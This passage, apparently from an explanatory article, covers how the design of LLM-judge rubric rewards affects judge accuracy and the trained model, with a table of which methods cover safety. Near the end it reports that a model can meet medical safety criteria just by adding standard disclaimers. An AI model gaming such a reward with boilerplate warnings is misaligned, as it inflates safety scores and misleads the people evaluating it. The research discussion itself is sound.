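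Other changes affected judge accuracy and training in the same direction. Scoring all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced the worse model in 10 of 16 comparisons. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria near the start and middle of the list. Giving the verdict before the explanation produced the best model in 12 of 16 settings and was the most accurate order in five of eight. Many judge prompts ask for the explanation first, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's faulty explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict.

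Many of these differences are about the size of the variation between repeated runs. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge in training, ratings raised one model's HealthBench score only from 0.261 to 0.269. The final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is also from the same family as that judge and may share some of its preferences.

### Which results cover safety?

| Change to the reward | Material | Safety content |
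|---|---|---|
| Groups with failure clauses | Medicine, science, dialogue, writing | Emergency referrals and delays to urgent care, in medicine |
| Two judges | Medicine, science | Separate result for emergency referrals |
| Dependencies between criteria | Medicine, law, writing | Some HealthBench criteria, with no separate result |
| Verdict format | Medicine, science | Some medical criteria, with no separate result |
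| Capped scores | Writing | None |
| Normalising each criterion first | Tool use, maths, code | None |
| Rescaling with a gate | Questions about images | None |

We can only infer that the last three methods extend to safety. The direct evidence is all medical, and the safety criterion there is often whether the response includes a warning. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy such criteria with standard disclaimers, so a higher safety score may just mean more disclaimers. A more specific result is that RaRE's best version did better on emergency referrals than every single judge whose results the researchers broke down by topic.

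None of these studies reports separately on dangerous requests that a model should refuse, as OpenAI's did for safe-completions.
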